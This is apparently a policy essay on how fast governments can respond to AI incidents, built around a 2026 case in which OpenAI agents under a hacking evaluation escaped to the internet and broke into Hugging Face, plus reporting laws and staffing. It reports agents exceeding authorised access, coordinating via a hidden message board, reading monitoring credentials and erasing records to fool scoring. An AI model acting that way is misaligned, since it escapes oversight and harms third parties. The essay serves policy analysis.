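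In an example with invented numbers, an unprepared government takes 30 days to detect and respond to an incident: 10 to detect it, 3 to establish the cause, 2 to notify the right people, 3 to assemble them, 5 to confirm its legal authority, 4 to deliberate and 3 to carry out its decision. It then adds two kinds of preparation, one after the other.

| Steps | Unprepared | With contacts, staff and legal powers ready | With better monitoring as well |
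|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and establish the cause | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Notify, assemble, confirm authority | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Deliberate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carry out | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total days | 30 | 22 | 12 |

The contacts, staff and legal powers cut three of the steps from 10 days to 2, which lowers the total from 30 days to 22. In the formula, p is one third and k is 5. Even if those three steps took no time, the total would still be 20 days. Better monitoring then cuts the first two steps from 13 days to 3, which lowers the total from 22 days to 12. Deliberation and execution still take 7 days, so the total can't fall below 7 however much money is spent on the other five steps.

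A step's share of the total delay matters more than how much it can be sped up. Once the government has its lawyers and contact lists in place, making those three steps twice as fast again saves one day, while halving the original 10 days of detection saves five. A government could easily get this wrong, because officials can see how long the lawyers take but don't notice the days that pass before they learn of the trouble.

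The same arithmetic helps with the choice between capacities and prepared decisions. An if-then commitment removes the 4 days of deliberation, which are 13% of the unprepared government's total. The saving rises to 30% if the statute behind the commitment also settles the legal question. That government would still need at least three weeks to learn that the condition had been met and to enforce the rule. For the government that takes 12 days, the 4 days of deliberation are a third of the total. So prepared decisions save a larger share of the time as capacities improve, and a government that relies on rules alone will apply them late.

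The formula assumes that each step starts when the one before it ends, but in practice some steps overlap. If the lawyers start work as soon as the news arrives, the 3 days of assembling fall within their 5 days. The unprepared total then drops to 27 days, and assembling faster saves no time.

It also assumes that preparation does not affect the other steps. A more sensitive monitor will probably raise more false alarms, and investigators have to rule each of them out, so speeding up the first step can slow the second. Shortening the second step too much reduces accuracy. In the earlier example, a drop in accuracy from 100% to 70% did as much harm as a drop in the chance of responding in time from 80% to 44%.

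### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and OpenAI had not intended them to attack any outside company. The incident is useful here because both companies published dates precise enough to show how long each step took. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

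| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent uses an exposed credential that belongs to a Hugging Face user |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices cases of internet access that the rules forbid |
| 27 June | A security alert; on-call staff investigate and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Another alert; staff take a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
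| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion, which reaches Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
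| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the unreleased family of models behind most of the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish their reports |

Accounts of when the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident began differ by a day or more. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack from 9 July. According to OpenAI's report, agents were on the public internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July. A policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, puts the escape at around 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face at 11 July. These accounts are probably dating different events.

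The more important disagreement is about when OpenAI first had evidence. In July, Forlini relayed a Reuters report that employees began to see signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and Covino and colleagues also give "July 18 or 19". OpenAI's later report confirms the alert on 19 July but adds alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the sighting in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these earlier signs. Some OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem almost eight weeks before the alert on 19 July, whereas someone relying on the July accounts would have concluded that the company took about ten days to notice.

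Questions remained after the August report. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found in September that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. OpenAI replied that its report had covered the events of that day, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity went further than the report described. Neither they nor OpenAI found any evidence that it was part of the July attack. An outsider had discovered the activity about four months after it began, using traces outside OpenAI. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned their own agents were responsible only after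 an AI safety group had found the activity.

The independent investigation doesn't settle these points either. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out 36 days after OpenAI admitted its part. OpenAI had asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). So the dates of the missed warnings, and of everything OpenAI did after 13 July, rest mainly on the company's own account, though OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

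### Detection and attribution took longest

About 282 hours passed from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July until staff began stopping the evaluation. OpenAI did not notice for the first 276 hours, or 98% of that time. The remaining five and a half hours were between the alert and the first stopped runs, so an instant response to the alert would have shortened the total by 2%.

Those hours still mattered, because at 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Damage builds up unevenly during a response, and some of the worst damage to OpenAI itself came after the alert. The formula doesn't account for this because it measures only time. In a fast-moving incident, saving an hour after detection may prevent more damage than saving a day before it.

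The result also depends on where the clock starts.

| Starting point | Time until staff stopped the evaluation for good |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access, about 26 May | about 54 days |
| First security alert, 27 June | 22 days |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 11.7 days |
| Alert on 19 July | 5.6 hours |

Measured from the earlier starting points, detection is no longer the slow step. On 27 June, people at OpenAI traced what they had detected to ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server. But OpenAI says that when staff dealt with the compromised server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about this message board or understand its significance. The information had not reached them even though they worked at the same firm, with none of the confidentiality and legal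 barriers that separate a company from a ministry.

The events of early July also fit Gruetzemacher's warning about relaxing containment too soon. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but the models that had attacked the server were still running. By a few minutes past midnight that night, agents were on the internet again.

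Hugging Face was much quicker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, puts the detection "earlier this week", which would mean Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July. The company either took two days to notice the attack, or noticed at once and took two days to expel the intruder. Either way, this took about two days from the first access to its production systems.

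Unluckily for defenders, about two thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions fell on that Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that such signals didn't always get through that quickly before.

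Hugging Face also ended the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, by closing the weakness, replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. The victim of an attack can often skip the second step, finding the cause. A government cannot skip it if it wants to stop the attack at its source, because it has to know which company to order to act. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but nobody could name the company responsible until 20 July. Until then, even a government with a crisis team on standby, an emergency power in law and a direct line to every other capital would have had no company to give an order to.

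OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored on an outside service, and called again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the link then. According to Covino and colleagues, state laws probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, so what happened in those days depended on whom the companies chose to call.

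Preparation could have shortened the search for a cause in other ways. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time at the start because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle the attack code in the logs, so it switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. It now advises defenders to choose and test a model before they need one. This capacity is inexpensive, and a government's technical team could copy it.

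OpenAI also could probably have detected the trouble far sooner with a tool it already owned. When it later ran the automatic review system from its public products on a set of records from the incident, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not been using it in the research environment where the agents were working. How soon anyone acted would also have depended on how many harmless actions the system flagged each day. An adversary could make detection harder. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of what they had done, mainly to fool the test's scoring, and investigators need such records to establish a cause.

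Gruetzemacher suggests that extreme events could be much simpler to detect and verify than lesser ones, so a catastrophic loss of control might be easier to notice than the July break-in. The break-in was a deviation on Apollo's scale, since both companies contained it within weeks. But it is more useful to notice a loss of control before it becomes catastrophic, when it may look much like the alert of 27 June.

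On that day no step was slow. The monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff judged that they did not need to stop it. Speeding up any of these steps would have produced the same mistake sooner. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also clarifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The escalation rules are prepared decisions, and they suit a company well because it loses a few days of research if it stops a test for no reason. Deciding in advance who has the authority is a capacity, and a government can copy it at almost no cost.

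## Incident-reporting duties and other channels to government

On 27 June 2026, some of OpenAI's staff knew that its agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server, but the company probably had no legal duty to tell any government. A reporting duty requires a company to pass on part of what it knows. It can shorten the time between discovery and notification, but it can't make the company discover a problem sooner.

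### What a reporting duty contains

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of three such US state laws already in force. The duty applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, says only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

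These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone takes, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to a death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

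"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control.

Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours and must report to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer has to work out which authority to contact while the emergency is under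 way.

A report to the portal must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The office must review the report and may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section gives the office no power to question the developer or give it orders.

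### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions but allow much less time. New York's governor signed the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. That was five days before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's production systems.

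The EU's incident-reporting rules are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The deadline depends on the type of harm, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

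| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | Applies to companies that sign it |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
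| Usual limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has facts for a reasonable belief | has facts for a reasonable belief | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Theft or escape of model weights | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Yes, within 5 days |
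| Updates | Optional | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report |

The most important difference is in the row on model weights. Suppose a model copies itself to a server outside its developer's control. For anyone worried about loss of control, the window may open at that moment. Under the EU Code, the developer has five days to report it. Under the three state laws, the copying is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. The state definitions mostly require harm, which makes them a poor trigger for warnings about something that may be irreversible by the time harm occurs.

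Under the EU Code, the first report must also include the chain of events, what the company is doing about the incident, and what it recommends the authorities do. A root-cause analysis can follow. The recommendations give officials a proposal to work from, which could save some deliberation, although they come from the company with the most to lose.

The New York law is the easiest to correct because its new office may consider extra reporting requirements by regulation, including information on what happened after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature each year. New York's approach is close to what Winter and Bullock want, with powers set in statute and details left to an agency. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their offices, and require each developer to name three people officials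 can contact. The contact list will probably save more time in an emergency than most of the longer provisions.

Enforcement is weak. In New York and Illinois, a "large" developer (one with revenue above $500 million) that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first penalty is thus at most 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these penalties.

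### Deadlines in a two-week window

Suppose a window opens when the trouble begins and closes 14 days later. The table shows how many days are left when a report is due, for three different delays in discovery. In the last column, the company takes 12 days to discover the trouble, as long as OpenAI took to link the agents to the break-in after they returned to the internet on 8 July.

| Limit | Discovered at once | Discovered after 5 days | Discovered after 12 days |
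|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California; EU, other serious harm) | 1 day too late | 6 days too late | 13 days too late |
| 10 days (EU, death) | 4 days left | 1 day too late | 8 days too late |
| 5 days (EU, cybersecurity breach) | 9 days left | 4 days left | 3 days too late |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 11 days left | 6 days left | 1 day too late |
| 2 days (EU, critical infrastructure) | 12 days left | 7 days left | None left |
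| 24 hours (states, imminent danger) | 13 days left | 8 days left | 1 day left |

Even if a company notices a problem immediately, it can take the full time California allows and report after the window has closed. It may report earlier, but a government can't plan on that, and a company in the middle of an incident has reasons to wait until the deadline.

The 72-hour rule is much better but may still be too slow. In the invented example, the prepared government needed seven days, four to deliberate and three to carry out its decision. If the company takes five days to notice the trouble and reports it 72 hours later, the government has only six days left. A 24-hour limit would leave it eight. If the company takes 12 days to notice, no deadline helps much.

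A shorter deadline also means the first report will contain more guesses. The EU Code handles this by calling for a brief early report and fuller ones later, but the updates are due every four weeks, so a company could send its first update two weeks after the window closed. Updates every day or two would suit a fast incident better.

How a law defines the start of the reporting period may matter as much as the number of days allowed. A company might investigate for a week before it accepts that it has "discovered" an incident in California's sense, but it would form a reasonable belief sooner. Even the reasonable-belief test leaves room for argument, because the state acts do not define whose knowledge counts. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had worrying evidence, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not.

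### The break-in that nobody had to report

An Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Covino and colleagues concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of all three state laws. That seems right for the categories that require a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The incident came closer to meeting the deception category. OpenAI's models did try to erase or alter some records of what they had done, and one could argue that ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke that behaviour, since it tests skill at attacking software. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

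Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that the governor vetoed, says it was a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the hack (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

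A lower threshold probably wouldn't have sped up reporting of the attack itself, since OpenAI made the link on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within the EU's five-day limit. But if California had required reports of near misses within 72 hours, the alert of 27 June would have led to one by 30 June, eight days before the agents got back onto the internet. The EU Code defines near misses but asks for data on them only when they are connected to a serious incident. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask every frontier company how often its internal agents exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those cases any government heard about. Without those figures, it is unclear whether a near-miss rule would produce ten reports a year or ten thousand.

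There seems to be no public count of the reports California has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary of incidents. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even legislators may receive the reports with trade secrets blacked out. Secrecy makes companies more willing to write candidly, but it will also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the duty works.

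### Whistleblowers

An employee can sometimes warn a government before the company decides there is anything to report. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks, though California's general law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside firms that test models get no protection from retaliation, even though they may see problems that the company's own staff miss. The Illinois act defines covered employees similarly, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

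The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would forbid retaliation against anyone who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would apply even if nobody had broken a law. This matters because most of what could go wrong with AI is still legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been lawful and might have done serious damage. They were still urging Congress to pass the bill in April 2026.

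The EU protects people who disclose violations of EU law, and since August 2026 this has included violations of the AI Act. The protection generally doesn't cover people who disclose dangers that break no EU law. The voluntary Code of Practice goes further, listing non-retaliation against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks as one of several signs of a healthy company. Because most frontier developers are in the United States, Winter and Bullock expect European protection to bring in much less information than American protection would.

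If managers are withholding evidence, a whistleblower could inform the government weeks or months sooner. But legal protection doesn't help if employees see no reason to complain, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff don't seem to have believed that the evaluation was dangerous enough to stop. Companies' official internal channels are also slow. Illinois will require large developers to offer an anonymous internal process, with a monthly update for the person who complained and a quarterly summary for directors. If there were only two weeks to act, an employee who complained might well not get an answer in time.

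### Access before release

All these channels open after something goes wrong or somebody becomes alarmed. In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Unlike the state laws, it sets no computing threshold for the models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) will decide which models those are, according to Crowell & Moring.

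If a government finds a dangerous ability on the fifth day of the thirty days before a model's release, it has more than three weeks to talk to the developer before the public can use the model. It may not need emergency powers if the developer agrees to wait.

The weakness is that the period counts back from a release. The July attack came partly from a model that OpenAI had not released, and in a software-driven takeoff the systems that matter most might work inside a company for months before customers see them. Covino and colleagues therefore want the government to state that the framework applies as soon as a company begins to use a model internally. That would be a large improvement for little effort, but the framework is voluntary, so it works only while companies choose to take part. It also rests on an executive order, so it could disappear as easily as the Biden-era reporting rule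 did. Outsiders can't check how it is going, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the government will not discuss it.

State law comes closer to showing officials what happens inside a company. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If a company files every 91 days, there is about a 15% chance that a summary will fall due within a two-week window that opens on a random day. Quarterly filings can help officials understand a company in advance, but they will rarely be what alerts them.

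### Companies that tell each other

Sometimes a warning reaches another company before it reaches a ministry. Covino and colleagues propose a common format for security alerts about AI agents, lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an exchange where model and cloud companies would detect attacks together. A shared format might have prompted OpenAI and Hugging Face to compare technical evidence when they first spoke on 17 July. Identifiers would help less against an agent that hijacks someone else's account, because the agent would appear under the account holder's identity.

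Competition law can also discourage rivals from talking to each other. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments state explicitly that companies may share certain safety information without breaching antitrust rules, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would cost almost nothing and need no new agency, but the government would depend on one of the companies to pass on what they learn.

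### The cryptography disclosure

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government before the public, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

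None of the four reporting regimes would have required this. Nobody was hurt, no model escaped, and a mathematical discovery is not an incident under any of the definitions. But a government would want to know about such a discovery early. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to speed up their move to the new standards. If the NSA was acting on what the companies had told it, the early warning let the government begin protecting its own systems at least three days before the public knew.

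The case favours voluntary disclosure, but disclosure was easy because the discovery made both companies look capable, neither had done anything wrong, and secrecy served them and the government equally. The alerts of May and June were embarrassing, and OpenAI disclosed them only in August. Companies probably volunteer good news and shared problems more readily than their own failures, so a legal duty is most useful for failures. The duty should also cover dangerous abilities found in testing, since a company could one day find one that it would rather keep.

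### Whether anyone can use the reports

A sceptic could doubt that reporting saves much time. In the invented example, notification took two of the 30 days, so instant notification would have saved 7% of the total. A report that nobody understands would not save even that, because it would sit in a queue. The three state laws require officials to review incident reports but set no deadline for doing so. Covino and colleagues complain that the reports are little more than summaries, which leave officials with nothing to act on. LawAI finds it unclear what a report under SB 53 would lead to. OpenAI's own staff misjudged the alert of 27 June despite having full access to their systems, so a state official with one paragraph to go on would probably not have done better.

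The two-day figure understates the benefit of a reporting duty because it assumes that somebody always passes on the news. A duty helps most when a company would otherwise keep quiet, because notification can then take months or never happen.

Winter and Bullock answer the sceptic that agencies learn by doing. Officials who start collecting information now will know how to analyse it and keep it secure by the time it is urgently needed, whereas an agency that starts in a crisis will make worse decisions and handle companies' secrets less safely. They think the burden would be tiny. The abandoned Biden-era rule would have required roughly five companies to send one email each every few months, and the companies objected to details of the rule but not to its basic idea.

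I find this persuasive only if reports actually arrive.

The state reporting thresholds are so high that an office might wait years for its first incident report and learn very little in the meantime. The quarterly summaries help somewhat, since five large developers would supply about 20 a year, but reading a company's risk assessment is different practice from working out what went wrong in an incident that has just happened. A duty to report near misses and escaped weights would give officials regular cases, most of them harmless, but it would also create more paperwork and false alarms.

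The same argument applies to which government should receive the reports. Winter and Bullock think that states generally lack the ability to handle detailed reports and that the federal government should collect them, but there is no federal duty to report incidents or internal models. Each state law lets a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead, though New York would still require a copy of any report. The cryptography case shows why the recipient matters. The NSA employs specialists who could understand the finding, and replacement standards already existed, so the agency had something useful to tell the networks it protects. A state emergency office would have had to forward the message first.

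Governments could remove one delay at almost no expense if the office that receives incident reports decided in advance who opens a report at night or on a weekend, how many hours that person has to read it, and whom they call if it looks serious. These arrangements would leave open what the government does about the incident.

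## Technical staff and crisis exercises

Trained staff shorten two of the seven steps, establishing the cause and deliberating, and make it more likely that the government picks the right measure. When an incident report arrives at night, an official has to decide whether it is serious. If she has spent a year testing AI models, she can ask the company for the right logs, compare its account with earlier cases and give ministers a few workable options by morning. Without that experience, she may spend the first days learning what an AI agent is.

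The better choice probably matters more than the saved days. In the invented 30-day example, finding the cause and deliberating took 7 days together, so staff who halved both would save three and a half days, or 12% of the total. Accuracy has a larger effect. In the earlier example of a government choosing between two policies, waiting with full capacity was worth

q × (150r − 50) − 5,

where q is the chance of responding in time and r is the chance that officials identify the situation correctly. With q at 0.8 and r at 0.7, this comes to 39. If better staff raise r to 0.85, it comes to 57. If r stays at 0.7, even a government that always responded in time would get only 50.

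### Checking what a company says

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were experienced and had OpenAI's cooperation. A ministry without experienced investigators would have had to rely on the company's own account.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government have such people in place in advance. It would post auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors at power plants, and regularly interview employees. It would also staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. An auditor at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June the same day. She might still have judged it harmless, as OpenAI's staff did, but she would have had less reason to want that conclusion.

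Officials can also test a model themselves if a suitable test exists, but building one takes a long time. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about ordinary-looking chemistry that could also serve a harmful purpose. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre. They announced their partnership in February 2025 and published this first test 20 months later. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. A typical model answered half of them correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway.

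Scale keeps the questions secret because a model trained on them will score too well. A government could not commission a test like this within two weeks, but it could run one it already owned.

Somebody then has to interpret the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that testers must experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability. They must also read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. An official who has never done this would have only the score to judge the model by.

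### What three governments have built

The American centre is part of NIST, the standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). IFP divides the centre's work into four tasks and estimates the yearly cost of doing each fully: $3.5 million to bring experts into government, $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitor and test models, and $10.2 million to share the findings with industry and other countries. Support staff, computing and contractors bring the total to as much as $84 million.

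The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release and shares results with the United States. Winter and Bullock note that two successive British governments have made hiring researchers from frontier companies one of the institute's main performance targets. The European AI Office is also a regulator, so its budget would not be directly comparable with those of the British and American bodies. Winter and Bullock want the EU to hire faster and to resist political pressure to balance posts by nationality.

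They also say that the UK gives its institute roughly ten times as much money as the US gives its centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the American allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British budget, which would be around $80 million. The ratio depends on which American funds are counted. IFP adds a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, gives a figure of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, including the centre.

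| American figure | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's appropriation | $10 million | 8 |
| Appropriation plus a year's share of the loan | $15 million | 5 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 3 |
| All of NIST's AI work | $55 million | 1.5 |

The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which ended in September, so eight is probably the best current figure. "Roughly ten" is a little high, but it understates the gap in spending as a share of each country's budget. By IFP's calculation, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, 85 times the present appropriation, to match the share of its budget that the UK spends.

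IFP puts the full cost of one employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for at most 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. The $52 million for the four tasks would pay for about 150 people. The President's request for 2027 is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre needs, but officials prepared the request before the spring's new models showed a jump in hacking ability.

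Congress has been cautious about funding CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure.

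The centre has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. According to ABC News, one director lost the job within days of starting in April. On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported another director's departure. If the government had needed to assemble its experts that week, it would first have had to establish who led them. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

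### Experts on call

Governments can't employ everyone they might need in an emergency, and frontier companies can pay far more, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Winter and Bullock therefore suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts the government could call in during a crisis. They also propose reforming the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from institutions such as universities and state governments, so that agencies could borrow from companies too. IFP considers loans under the existing Act a stopgap that would not be enough even for a minimal centre.

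Other proposals would make short stints in government easier. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July that he wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill would extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts until 2035 and set research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside government.

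How soon a technical reservist can start work in a crisis depends largely on how much paperwork remains. She can't read classified evidence without a security clearance, and vetting can take months. She may also need a contract, her employer's permission and a secure computer. If the government has arranged all this beforehand, she could start on the day of the alert. If vetting begins only then, a two-week window could end before she can read the evidence. Advance clearance costs little and doesn't commit the government to any particular response, but clearances lapse and experts change jobs, so somebody has to keep the list current.

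Security clearances would not guarantee that reservists are available during a fast takeoff, because AI companies would most want to keep the same people at work. If one incident affected several companies or countries at once, they would all be calling on the same few hundred people. A reserve can add to a permanent team, but relying on one instead would be risky.

### Whose side the experts are on

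CNAS observes that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, so many reservists would come from them. If a government were deciding whether to order one company to shut down a system, that company's engineers would understand the system best, but they might own its shares and expect to return to it. Engineers from a rival might gain from the shutdown. Excluding both groups would leave academics, nonprofit testers and former employees, some of whom may still own shares.

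The government could have company engineers explain what the logs mean but keep them out of the decision, leaving permanent officials to recommend a measure. Max Fenkell of Scale draws a similar line, saying that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also builds tests for private companies, so this division protects its other business as well as the public. The division would be hard to maintain in an emergency, because whoever explains the evidence can make one option look much better than another. It would help if experts declared their financial interests when they joined the reserve, since nobody will have time to check them during the crisis.

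Company money raises the same problem. One bill that IFP supports would create a foundation to let industry and charities fund some of NIST's work, such as fellowships. That might bring in good people sooner, but a centre that depended on gifts from the companies it tests would have a reason to go easy on them.

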